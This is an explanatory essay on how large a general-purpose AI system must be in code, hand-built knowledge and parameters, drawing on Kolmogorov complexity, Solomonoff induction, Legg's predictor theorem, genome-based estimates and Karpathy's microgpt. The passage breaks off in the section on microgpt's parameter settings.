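# How large a general-purpose AI system must be in code and knowledge

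## Three ways to measure the size of an AI system

A general-purpose AI system can do many unrelated kinds of useful work, such as drafting a contract, finding a bug in a program or explaining a proof. Researchers have wanted to build one since the 1950s, but they have disagreed about how large it would have to be. Some expected a short program that would learn everything else, while others thought they would have to type in millions of facts. The language models that now come closest combine a program written by people with a much larger file of numbers produced by training.

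Part of the disagreement comes from the word "size", which can refer to three different quantities, and a system can be very small by one measure and very large by another. Code size is the length of the program people write, in lines or bits, excluding whatever the program later learns. Hand-built knowledge is the facts and rules that people enter into a system explicitly, as in Cyc, a long-running project to write down common sense for a machine. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers inside a neural network. They start out more or less random, and training adjusts them gradually until the network's outputs fit the data.

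General competence, the other term that needs defining, here means useful performance on many unrelated kinds of task, including tasks the builders did not prepare for. The last condition excludes a chess program packaged with a tax calculator and a route planner, however many such parts are added. It also matches what developers now want. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) observes that people expect modern systems to transfer to tasks and objectives that no one specified at training time. "Useful" is a loose standard, and the size a system needs may well depend on how high that standard is.

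### Converting each measure to bits

A bit is a binary digit, a byte is eight bits, and a plain-text character normally takes one byte. A program of 1,000 lines, at 40 characters a line, is therefore 40,000 bytes (40 kilobytes), or 320,000 bits.

Hand-built knowledge can be converted to bytes the same way, because people type it too. If a rule takes 100 characters to write in a formal notation, a million rules take 100 megabytes. This is only a rough measure of knowledge, because a wordier notation makes the same knowledge longer, and one general rule can replace thousands of specific ones.

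The size of a model's parameters is the number of parameters multiplied by the number of bits used to store each one. A model with 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits each takes 8 trillion bits, or 1 trillion bytes (1 terabyte), which is 25 million times the size of the 1,000-line program. The published files of Kimi K2, a language model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, are close to this size. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Base* model card gives 1 trillion total parameters, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured the files at 958.52 gigabytes.

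Eight bits per parameter is only one option, however. Developers often train with 16 or 32 bits per parameter and then round the numbers to save memory, which is called quantization. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models with downloadable weights, and in both models OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each. The larger has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 gibibytes (65.3 gigabytes), an average of about 4.5 bits per parameter. The smaller averages about 5.3 because the parts OpenAI left at higher precision make up a larger share of it. At 32 bits per parameter, the larger model would take up about 467 gigabytes. A difference in file size between two models may therefore mostly reflect how much their developers rounded, not their parameter counts.

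### Total and active parameters

The parameter count itself has two versions. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary "dense" network every token passes through nearly all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model the designers replace one large block in each layer (the feed-forward network) with many parallel blocks, the "experts", and add a small router that scores the experts afresh for each token. Only the few with the highest scores run. In the notation of *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026), the layer's output for a token with internal representation $h$ is

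$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{TopK}(s(h))} g_i(h)\, E_i(h),$$

where $s(h)$ are the router's scores, $E_i$ is the $i$-th expert and $g_i$ is the weight its score earns it. Total parameters are all those the model holds. Active parameters are those it uses for any one token.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a mid-sized model with 23 mixture-of-experts layers. Each layer contains 128 experts of about 10 million parameters, plus a shared block of about 20 million that every token uses. The expert layers have 29.8 billion parameters in total. The router picks 6 of the 128 experts in each layer, so a single token uses only 1.8 billion of these parameters. With its other components, the model has 31.75 billion parameters.

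Its active count is 3.31 billion without the input embeddings (the table that turns each token into a list of numbers) and 3.75 billion with them. OpenAI leaves this table out of its active counts. This counting choice alone changes the figure by 13%, so small gaps between published figures may not mean much.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Stored size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
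| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% | 13.7 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | 65.3 GB |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 958.5 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | about 1.5 TB (estimate) |

The last row comes from the model card for *Kimi K3*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) ranks Kimi K3 as the largest model with downloadable weights released up to late July 2026. The model's router selects 16 of 896 experts per token. The card lists the same 4-bit format that OpenAI used, and the 1.5-terabyte estimate assumes 4.25 bits per parameter. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Kimi K2, but on that assumption its file is only about 50% larger.

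Which parameter count better describes a model's size depends on the resource being measured. *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints* (2026) explains that total parameters determine how much memory the model occupies, while active parameters drive the computation per token. The total is the natural measure of how much a system has to contain, since any token might use any expert. The active count is closer to how much of the system is used at one moment.

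### How short the file could be

So far the measures describe files as they sit on a disk, and a file can be far longer than it needs to be. Theorists have a standard measure of the shortest it could get. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object and then stops. For a string $x$,

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\},$$

where $U$ is a fixed general-purpose computer, $p$ a program for it and $|p|$ the program's length.

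Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, start with a string of 10,000 ones. The string is long, but a one-line loop prints it, so its complexity is small. The digits of pi look patternless, but a short program prints them too. A record of 10,000 fair coin tosses, however, almost certainly can't be reproduced by a program much shorter than the record, because there are too few short programs to produce every string. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

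The definition depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Putting a Java compiler written in LISP in front of a Java program turns it into a LISP program. The compiler's length is the same for every string, so the two complexities never differ by more than a fixed amount. A worse problem is that no program can compute $K$ for arbitrary strings, but one can run a compressor such as gzip and use the length of its output as an estimate from above.

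Kolmogorov complexity gives an odd result for a trained network. A training program produces the weights from some data and a random starting point, so their Kolmogorov complexity cannot exceed the combined length of the program, the data and the random numbers, give or take a constant. Finzi and colleagues consider AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself, without any human games. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the large file of weights contains almost nothing beyond them, even though the trained system plays better than any human. Finzi and colleagues think, reasonably, that this conclusion "is clearly missing the mark".

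The definition ignores computing time. The short program can regenerate the weights only by repeating all of the training. Finzi and colleagues therefore propose a measure that limits computing time. Among the programs that run within a given limit, they look for the one that minimizes the sum of the program's length and the number of bits still needed to specify the data given the program. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with the same limit can extract. On this view, the strategy in AlphaZero's weights can count as information, because an observer with too little computing power to repeat the training could not get it from the rules.

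A theorem of Gregory Chaitin's also limits what anyone can prove about the minimum size of an AI system. It implies that, for any given formal system of mathematics, there is some length $L$ such that the formal system cannot prove that any particular string has complexity greater than $L$. Finzi and colleagues estimate that $L$ is often no more than a few thousand on typical machines, while frontier models contain terabytes. So nobody can prove that a particular terabyte of weights could not be generated by a program of a few kilobytes. Evidence about the minimum size of a capable system has to come from building smaller ones, or from arguments that take computing time into account.

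Even with time counted, stored bits can greatly overstate what a network has learned. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measured this with a thought experiment. Alice and Bob both have the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, but only Alice has the labels, which she must send to Bob. Sending the labels without a model takes 166 kilobits. If she first sends a trained network, its weights as 32-bit numbers take over 428 megabits, far more than the labels themselves.

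In prequential coding, Alice and Bob instead start with the same untrained network. Alice sends the first few labels, and both train on them. Their copies now make the same predictions, so she can send the next batch in a shorter code that uses few bits where the network predicts correctly. They repeat this until she has sent all the labels. The total for labels and model was 45.3 kilobits, for a network that classified 93.3% of new images correctly, slightly better than the one behind the 428-megabit figure. Alice never sends the weights, but Bob needs the images, the training code and enough time to train.

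Those 45.3 kilobits describe both the network and the labels. A common rule of thumb estimates the network's share by subtracting the bits the finished network would have needed to encode the same labels. The remainder is called the prequential regret. Finzi and colleagues use this estimate but call the argument for it heuristic. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports it with a theorem that, on average, the regret is at least as large as the description length of the trained weights, when that length is measured against the range of weights the training procedure tends to produce. The regret can therefore serve as an upper limit on what the network has learned, and Blier and Ollivier's figures suggest that this limit can be thousands of times lower than the file size. But their network was large for its small data set, which is the situation where Finzi and colleagues expect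 raw file size to be most misleading.

### Architecture and content

Arguments about the future of AI often depend on distinguishing a system's architecture, its general machinery, from its content, the particular things it knows. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for instance, disagreed about whether progress would be mostly in architecture or in content. One proposal defines architecture size as the number of bits of source code, and content size as the number of bits needed to store the learned model, such as all the numbers in a neural network. This is appealing because both sizes can be read off a disk.

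It is less clear what belongs in the source code. A short training script calls on standard machine-learning libraries, and the optimizer in such a library arguably contributes more to training than the script does. The library should count when estimating what it would take to build the system from nothing, but probably not when identifying what distinguishes the system from others, because people also use the same library to train spam filters. Hardware raises the same question, since a chip can do in circuitry what would otherwise need code.

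In Kolmogorov's theory, switching programming languages changes an object's measured complexity by at most a constant. That constant is negligible next to a very long string, but it may be larger than a program of a few kilobytes, so the theory does not settle how to measure small programs. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that an exact complexity for one particular object is not very meaningful. A line count therefore needs a note about which libraries it includes.

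Content is hard to measure for two reasons. One could argue that the training data, much of it written by people, should be counted along with the learned model, much as an adult's knowledge owes something to the culture they grew up in. Engineers can also shrink a network after training. Blier and Ollivier cite compression work that reduced an accurate CIFAR10 network to about 14 megabits, a thirtieth of the 428 megabits. If engineers can only produce the small network by first training the large one, it is not obvious which size the task requires.

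The line between architecture and content is also unclear. A built-in data structure that suits only one kind of task could count as either machinery or knowledge. Changing a setting from 10 layers to 100 adds one character to the source code but multiplies the number of weights in those layers by roughly ten. Some would rather count hours of programming than bits, because content a machine learns by itself takes people no extra effort to write. Hand-built knowledge fits the two-way split worst, since people write it, as they do code, but it consists of particular facts, as content does, which is a good reason to measure it separately.

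There are therefore three ways to measure how large a general-purpose system must be. The first is the length of the program that people have to write before the system can learn the rest. The second is the number of facts and rules, if any, that they have to enter by hand. The third is the number of parameters, in total and active for each token, that training has to set before the system can do tasks that nobody prepared it for.

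## How short a general learning program could be

A theorem sets a minimum length for programs that can learn every pattern up to a given complexity. Biology suggests a maximum for how long the program that people write needs to be, because people are generally competent and grow from a genome that would fit on a memory stick.

### A learner that fits on one line

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence of data. It considers every possible computer program, keeps those whose output agrees with the data so far, and gives more weight to the shorter ones. In the notation of *Solomonoff-Inspired Hypothesis Ranking with LLMs for Prediction Under Uncertainty* (2025), the probability of a string $x$ is

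$$P(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-|p|},$$

where the sum covers every program $p$ that makes the computer $U$ print a string beginning with $x$. The symbols $U$ and $|p|$ mean the same as in the definition of Kolmogorov complexity, so each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. The probability that the next symbol is $a$ is then $P(xa)/P(x)$.

Suppose the data so far are 01010101. Suppose also that the shortest program that alternates forever is 20 bits long, while the shortest one that prints these eight symbols and then only ones is 30 bits long. The alternating program has $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times the weight of the other, so the method assigns a high probability to 0 as the next symbol. If the next symbol is 1 instead, the method has made one wrong prediction. It then discards the alternating program and uses the other one.

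Solomonoff's method learns fast. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives a known bound on its errors. If a predictor that already knows the true probabilities makes $E$ errors, Solomonoff's method makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$. For example, if the informed predictor makes 10,000 errors, the number of extra errors is at most some fixed multiple of 100.

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter devised, applies the same idea to an agent that acts and receives rewards. It chooses its action at step $k$ by

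$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-|q|}.$$

$a$, $o$ and $r$ are actions, observations and rewards, $m$ is the last step of the agent's life, and each $q$ is a program that might be the agent's environment. The sum on the right is Solomonoff's weighting. The bracket is the total reward still to come. The alternating sums average over what the environment may do, and the maxima pick the best action at every later step. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a formal score of intelligence, which is an agent's average reward over all computable environments, with the simpler ones weighted more heavily. By construction, no agent scores higher than AIXI. Hutter, in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), sees no a priori reason why ideal rational behavior should lack a description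 this simple.

Neither formula can run on a computer. The sums have infinitely many terms, and finding them requires knowing which programs eventually print the right string and which run forever without printing it. Turing proved that no program can decide this in general. Hutter describes AIXI as closer to a definition than an algorithm because it is "only limit-computable", meaning that a program could print guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody could tell when they had settled.

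The weights in the formulas also depend on the choice of computer $U$, and a different $U$ favors different programs. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, contrasts Solomonoff's proposal with the established view among Bayesian philosophers that learning from experience is justified only relative to a starting set of probabilities, so no starting set is universal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the dependence explicit by giving Solomonoff's method an "information vantage point", meaning a computer with access to some extra information. The paper proves that another predictor can beat the method from that vantage point by no more than the information about the data that the predictor already contained. If that is right, a longer program has two advantages over an ideal short one, prior information about the particular data and a practical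 running time.

### Why a universal predictor must be long

One might hope for a short program that does run and is nearly as general. In 2006 Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proved in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that there is no such program, at least for one strong meaning of "general". His predictor is a program that reads any finite string of bits and always returns a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if, from some point on, every guess is right. He lets it have as much time, memory and data as it likes. The theorem is that a predictor able to learn every sequence of Kolmogorov complexity up to $n$ must itself have complexity of about $n$ or more:

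$$p \in P_n \;\Rightarrow\; K(p) > n - c,$$

where $P_n$ is the set of predictors with that ability and $c$ is a constant that does not depend on $n$.

The proof builds a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, the predictor might guess 0 first and then always guess the last bit it read.

| Bits so far | Prediction | Actual next bit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1 |
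| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 0 |

The result is 101010..., a very simple pattern, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. A programmer could fix this by having the predictor repeat the bit from two places back. It would then learn 101010..., but the same construction now produces 11001100..., and the predictor again gets every bit wrong.

The same thing happens to any predictor $p$. The program that writes the opposite sequence consists of $p$ and a few extra lines, which run $p$ on the bits so far and flip its prediction. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most $K(p) + c$, where $c$ is the length of the extra lines. Since $p$ gets every bit of this sequence wrong, it can learn all sequences of complexity at most $n$ only if $K(p) + c$ is more than $n$. Predicting with probabilities doesn't help, because the program can always write the bit to which $p$ gives the lower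 probability, and $p$ then does no better than random guessing.

Legg also shows that a length only slightly greater than $n$ is enough. His predictor stores a number $h$, which is how many programs of up to $n$ bits keep producing output forever. To make a prediction, it runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel, waits until $h$ of them have printed enough bits, and follows one that agrees with the data so far. Storing $h$ takes about $n$ bits, which is nearly the whole length of the predictor. This number is an odd sort of knowledge because it concerns no particular subject and no general procedure can calculate it.

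### How much the theorem demands in practice

A program that could learn every sequence any one-megabyte program can generate would need to be at least about a megabyte long, which is smaller than many phone apps.

Legg's condition is also much stronger than general competence. A pseudorandom number generator takes only a few lines of code, yet nobody could learn to predict a good one from its output. People would therefore fail the condition at quite small values of $n$, even though they can do a great many kinds of work. The theorem concerns the worst case, where the sequence is designed around the predictor's own code, and ordinary tasks don't usually arise that way.

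Nor does the theorem limit what a program can take in after it starts. Legg proves that for any level of complexity, however high, some very simple predictor can learn a sequence more complex than that. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that begins with a long random string and continues with zeros forever. A slightly longer program that looks for repeating blocks can learn a sequence whose block is a terabyte of coin tosses. By then it has stored a terabyte, although its code still fits on a page. In a neural network the weights are in the position of that stored block, and the theorem applies to the code that was there before them. (One could instead count a finished network, weights included, as the predictor, and treat the text it reads as the sequence. The minimum would then apply to code and weights together.)

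The sequences that require a long predictor are also extremely slow to generate. Legg describes one fixed predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the $n$th bit within $2^n$ steps once $n$ is large enough. After reading $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, then predicts the next bit using the first program in a fixed order whose output matches the bits read so far. Almost any sequence of practical interest meets this condition, so a short program can learn it given unlimited time. But after 100 bits of data, a single prediction takes about $2^{202}$ steps, or roughly $6 \times 10^{60}$.

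For AI, the relevant case is a predictor with limited time facing data generated in limited time. The opposite-sequence argument still works there, because flipping a bit takes little computation, and Legg notes that a version of the theorem holds for complexity measures that count computing time. He leaves open how long a predictor must be if it also has to learn quickly. He shows, by an argument similar to Chaitin's, that beyond a complexity of around 1,000 bits no one can prove that a particular predictor meets his condition, and he concludes that the search for very general predictors has to be mainly experimental. The same results apply to programs that learn to act for rewards, since they have to predict which actions will be rewarded.

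### The human genome as a working example

Evolution has already produced one general learner, the human, whose genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. DNA has four letters, so each base pair takes 2 bits and the whole genome takes about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) gives 3.2 billion base pairs and *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* (2022) gives 3.3 billion, which would add 25 and 50 megabytes respectively.

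An adult brain takes far more space if one lists its connections. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, works with $10^{11}$ neurons and $10^{14}$ synapses, the junctions between neurons. Naming one target among $10^{11}$ neurons takes $\log_2 10^{11}$, or about 37 bits, so the whole list comes to $3.7 \times 10^{15}$ bits. That is about 460 terabytes, without recording how strong any connection is, and nearly 600,000 times the size of the genome. (Zador rounds the gap up to "at least six orders of magnitude".)

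The list may greatly overstate what a person has learned, much as a file of weights can. *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks* (2021) contrasts the customary figure of $10^{14}$ bits, which comes from counting synapses, with the psychologist Thomas Landauer's 1986 estimate that the functional content of human memory is about $10^9$ bits, or 125 megabytes. The synapse-based figure is vastly larger than the raw genome, while Landauer's is somewhat smaller.

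Whichever count is used, the genome can't list every connection in the brain, so Zador concludes that it must contain rules for wiring. A rule can be as short as "connect to your four nearest neighbors", which is enough to wire a grid of any size, though the resulting network is simple.

The genome's size is only an upper limit on the length of those rules, since genomes evidently don't grow in step with brains. Zador mentions a lungfish with a genome more than 40 times as long as the human one. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and a genome of about 200 million bits, but *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) reports that a full table of which of its neurons connect takes about 90,000 bits. Still, most human genes may matter to the brain, since *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reports that over 90% of them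 are active in its development. Many of those must also do jobs that any cell needs, and it's hard to say what share is left for the design of a learner.

### Kurzweil, Myers and a million lines of code

In a talk in August 2010, the futurist Ray Kurzweil made the best-known attempt to convert the genome into a program length. The biologist PZ Myers quoted a press summary of the calculation in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. According to the summary, the genome is about 800 million bytes, or about 50 million after compression removes repetition. Half of that is for the brain, so the brain's design takes 25 million bytes, "or a million lines of code". In an earlier essay, Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, Kurzweil had compressed the same 800 million bytes to 23 million, so the compressed figure is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

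The last step of the calculation also underestimates the number of lines. Twenty-five bytes a line is plausible for typed code, but typed code is full of repetition, and Kurzweil had already removed the repetition from the genome. If source code compresses to a quarter of its length, 25 million compressed bytes correspond to 100 million typed ones, or 2.5 million lines of 40 characters. That is more than the original one million lines, but it doesn't change the conclusion much.

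Myers's more basic objection was that the genome is data, and the program is the whole development of the organism, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that Kurzweil's calculation would reduce to about 12 bytes. RHEB helps control cell growth through other proteins in two different complexes. Biologists learned this by experiment, and nobody could have inferred it from the sequence.

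Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to derive the brain from the genome. He was replying to people who thought a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. He argued that the genome limits how much information the brain contains before it interacts with its environment, and that the brain has many repeated structures, such as a module in the cerebellum with four types of neuron that recurs about ten billion times. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, replied that you can't limit the complexity of what grows from a seed by measuring the seed. He pointed out that you can't learn how much information is in the operating systems and games that run on an Intel chip by counting its transistors. He added that the brain's repeated units aren't identical, because each neuron has its own shape and connections.

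The chip comparison is good, but it seems to support Kurzweil on the narrower question. The games come from outside the chip, as memories and skills come from outside the genome, and neither counts toward the length of the program that was there first. Interactions inside the system add little complexity. The output of fixed rules applied to a starting file, like the weights that a training program produces, has a Kolmogorov complexity no higher than that of the file and the rules together, give or take a little. Myers has a much stronger case against the idea that a short description makes the brain easy to understand or simulate. Running the rules could take an enormous amount of computation, and one could not tell from the bytes how the result works.

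The neurologist Steven Novella, who sided mostly with Myers in *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), noticed a weak point in Kurzweil's wording, because no brain exists before it interacts with its environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organize itself, and the language areas need language. This is less of a problem for a learning program than for Kurzweil's account of the brain, because nobody expects the program to be competent before it receives data.

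### Experiments with a genomic bottleneck

Zador calls the compression of a large brain into a small genome the "genomic bottleneck", and he thinks the genome encodes much more than a learning algorithm. Spiders hunt from birth, and colts walk within hours. Deer mice dig burrows typical of their own species even when mothers of another species raise them. If he is right, some of the 775 megabytes encodes particular skills, and a program that only learns could be shorter. It could also learn more slowly, since young animals' learning speed may depend largely on what they are born with.

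Shuvaev and colleagues used artificial neural networks to test how far a set of skills can be compressed. A large network performs the task, and a much smaller "genomic" network generates its weights. Each neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and returns the weight, or strength, of the connection between them, so running it on every pair produces the whole large network. They trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle (500 times in the first test).

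For recognizing handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the small one 1,973, a 322-fold compression. The large network rebuilt from the small one classified 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained network. When the small network had 613 parameters, the score was 79%. Shuffling the generated weights, which kept their overall distribution the same, lowered the score to 10%, the level expected from guessing. On the CIFAR-10 pictures, a 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% after full training. A network that plays the video game BeamRider still performed well at about 3,500-fold compression.

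These compression factors are large, but a list of the brain's connections would be several hundred thousand times larger than the genome. Ordinary redundancy also accounts for some of the compression, since Shuvaev and colleagues note that engineers can often delete 90% of a network's weights with little loss. More importantly, the small networks mostly encoded a skill and did little to improve learning. The rebuilt picture classifier started with a higher score than a network with random weights, but then improved along the same curve. Starting from the digit network even slowed learning slightly when the task changed to pictures of clothing. Transfer did work from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers, where the compressed starting point was as good as the full set of weights. The method also doesn't model evolution, because it copies what each large network learned directly into its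 "genome", which doesn't happen in animals.

A newer experiment comes closer to a rule that keeps working as the task grows. In *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) built networks from copies of one module, adding a copy each time the task became harder. One task was to report whether the last $N$ bits contained an odd or even number of ones. If training sets the links between modules directly, the number of trained parameters grows in proportion to $NM^2$, where $M$ is the number of neurons in a module. With 80 neurons per module, each new link adds 6,400 weights. A small network with three layers of 16 neurons instead generated each weight from the positions of the two neurons it connects and the number of the module, and this network's parameter count stayed almost constant as $N$ rose. With modules of fewer than 60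 neurons, the generated links also withstood random disturbance better. Both tasks in the experiment were simple memory tests, so the result shows that short wiring rules can scale, but does not yet show that they can scale to anything like general competence.

Wiring rules can be looser than this and still produce useful behavior. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, who used an evolutionary search to adjust only the probabilities that one type of cell connects to another. The resulting networks could do some basic computations and control movement without learning. A table of connection probabilities between cell types is much shorter than a list of individual connections.

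### Estimates well below the whole genome

Kurzweil's calculation starts from the whole genome. In *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to his textbook on neural networks, the physicist Michael Nielsen starts instead from the difference between human and chimpanzee DNA, which is about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. He assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain, which leaves 125 million bits (about 16 megabytes). English text carries about 1 bit per letter, so this is equivalent to 25 million words, or some 30 King James Bibles, an amount that a group of people could understand between them.

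However, the figure measures only the difference between humans and chimpanzees. That difference is useless without what the two species share, just as a software patch is useless without the program it modifies, which can be a thousand times larger. Nielsen acknowledges that chimpanzees are remarkable thinkers and that the key to intelligence might lie mostly in what the species share, but he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the difference.

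Nielsen also considers whether the principles could be much shorter. In 2000 Mriganka Sur's group reported rerouting signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. That area developed a visual map like the visual cortex's, though less orderly, and the ferrets could learn to respond to flashes of light. This suggests that different parts of the cortex learn by a common method, although the tests covered only very crude vision. Nielsen also cites an opposing view from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who pointed to the brain's hundreds of distinct regions and thought that intelligence came from many different mechanisms, not a single principle. Nielsen replies that different-looking regions may still arise from shared principles. He leans toward a simple algorithm, but admits this is mainly because optimism is more productive in research.

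Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, believes that the neocortex, the large folded outer part of the brain, runs one learning algorithm throughout. A programmer who knew that algorithm would still need a table of which regions connect to which, with the type of each connection, and a set of adjustments for each region, such as when it should stop learning. Byrnes guessed, with very low confidence, that this information would take up a few kilobytes.

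The order of magnitude is plausible for the table. With 200 regions, a yes or no for every ordered pair takes 40,000 bits, or 5 kilobytes, and the connection types and adjustments would take more. But his guess leaves out the learning algorithm. It also leaves out the functions that other parts of the brain perform, such as marking human speech as worth attention, and whatever it takes to give the system suitable goals. If Minsky was right about the diversity of mechanisms, the estimate fails because its premise is false.

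| Quantity | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Byrnes's wiring plan for the neocortex | a few kilobytes |
| Nielsen's human–chimpanzee brain difference | 16 megabytes |
| Kurzweil's share of the genome for the brain | 25 megabytes |
| Landauer's functional memory of an adult | 125 megabytes |
| Human genome, uncompressed | 775 megabytes |
| Zador's list of an adult brain's connections | 460 terabytes |

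### The cell, the search and the culture

A genome needs a working cell to read it, and the egg supplies one. *A nonclassical symbolic theory of working memory, mental computations, and mental set* (2009) considers the objection that one must also count the procedure that turns the genetic code into a brain, and answers that this procedure is presumably much shorter than a description of the newborn brain. No measurement supports this postulate. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the cell and the laws of chemistry act as the computer $U$, and moving to an ordinary computer adds the length of a program that simulates them. That program might be fairly short, because physical laws are short to state and a cell's contents are partly random, but it would be far too slow to be practical. The genome therefore supports the claim that a short description of a general learner exists, but only weakly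 supports the claim that there is one that is both short and fast on existing computers.

*Decoding the Architecture of Living Systems* (2025) points out that noise in development and gene activity produces variation that no one could predict from the genome. A program probably wouldn't have to reproduce the specific noise of any one person's development, since identical twins develop with different noise and both normally grow up competent. It could presumably use any stream of random numbers instead, which would add almost nothing to its length.

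The difficulty of finding the genome is a more serious problem for anyone hoping to write an equivalent program. Zador describes evolution as an outer loop of learning around each individual's learning, with hundreds of millions of years and quadrillions of animals' lives as its data. A file of 25 million bytes has $2^{200{,}000{,}000}$ possible contents, so the right one can be very hard to find even though the file is small. (The number $h$ in Legg's predictor is an extreme case, since it is short to write down but impossible to calculate in general.) Evolution searches inefficiently, and Zador expects an artificial version to be much faster, so we can't predict how much searching people will need from how much evolution did. But a short genome doesn't show that success will be early or easy, because most of the work is in finding it.

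People also learn from a culture, and DNA alone makes no one a competent engineer or lawyer. A child who never meets language will lack abilities that any test of general competence would include. This objection counts much more against the idea that the genome contains intelligence than against using the genome to bound the size of the learning program, because culture is the counterpart of training data. A system built from an equally short program would still have to learn the rest from data. *A Theory of Natural Intelligence* estimates that a person takes in no more than gigabytes from upbringing, and Landauer's figure for memory is lower still, but both concern a single person. A system that does the work of many different specialists would need to absorb a good deal more.

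## How much code a language model and its agent programs use

The weights of a large language model can fill more than a terabyte, but the program that trains and runs a small one fits on a few printed pages. In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published such a program in 200 lines of Python. He describes it in *microgpt* as the complete algorithm and writes that "everything else is just efficiency".

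### From text to prediction and back

microgpt learns to invent first names from a list of about 32,000 real ones. It begins by splitting the text into tokens. Large models have a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, but in microgpt each token is a single letter. Adding a marker for the start and end of a name gives 27 tokens, so "emma" becomes the marker, the four letters and the marker again.

Each token has a row of 16 numbers in a learned table. A second table has a row for each position in the name. The program adds the two rows to get a vector (a list of numbers) that represents both the letter and its position.

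The next step, attention, brings in information from earlier letters. The program multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. It compares the current query with the key of every letter so far and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_t = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_t/\sqrt{d_h}}}{\sum_s e^{q\cdot k_s/\sqrt{d_h}}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t,$$

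where $t$ and $s$ run over the letters up to the current one and $d_h$ is the length of the query. If the query at the second "m" of "emma" closely matches the key of the "e", most of the output comes from the value of the "e". microgpt does this four times in parallel with queries of four numbers, joins the results and passes them through a fourth matrix.

A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. It expands the 16 numbers to 64, replaces negative values with zero and reduces the result to 16 numbers again. The attention and feed-forward steps each add their output to the vector they started with. These two steps make up one layer. microgpt has a single layer, while large models have a hundred or more.

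A final matrix turns the 16 numbers into 27 scores, which the program converts to a probability for each possible next token. The error, or loss, of one prediction is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Random guessing among 27 tokens gives a loss of about 3.3. After 1,000 rounds of training the loss is about 2.37, which corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 9%, compared with about 4% for random guessing.

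To reduce the loss, the program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect it. It records every step in computing the loss, then works backward, multiplying the rates of change at each step. Karpathy's example is $L = ab + a$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. The rate of change with respect to $a$ is $b + 1 = 4$, so raising $a$ by 0.001 raises $L$ by 0.004. The Adam optimizer uses running averages of these rates to move each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The program then repeats this procedure for the next name.

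After training, the parameters stay fixed. To generate a name, the program draws a token at random according to the predicted probabilities, feeds it back in as input, and repeats this until it draws the end marker. The names it produced include "kamon", "karai" and "vialan".

### The same lines at every size

The number of parameters in microgpt depends on four settings:

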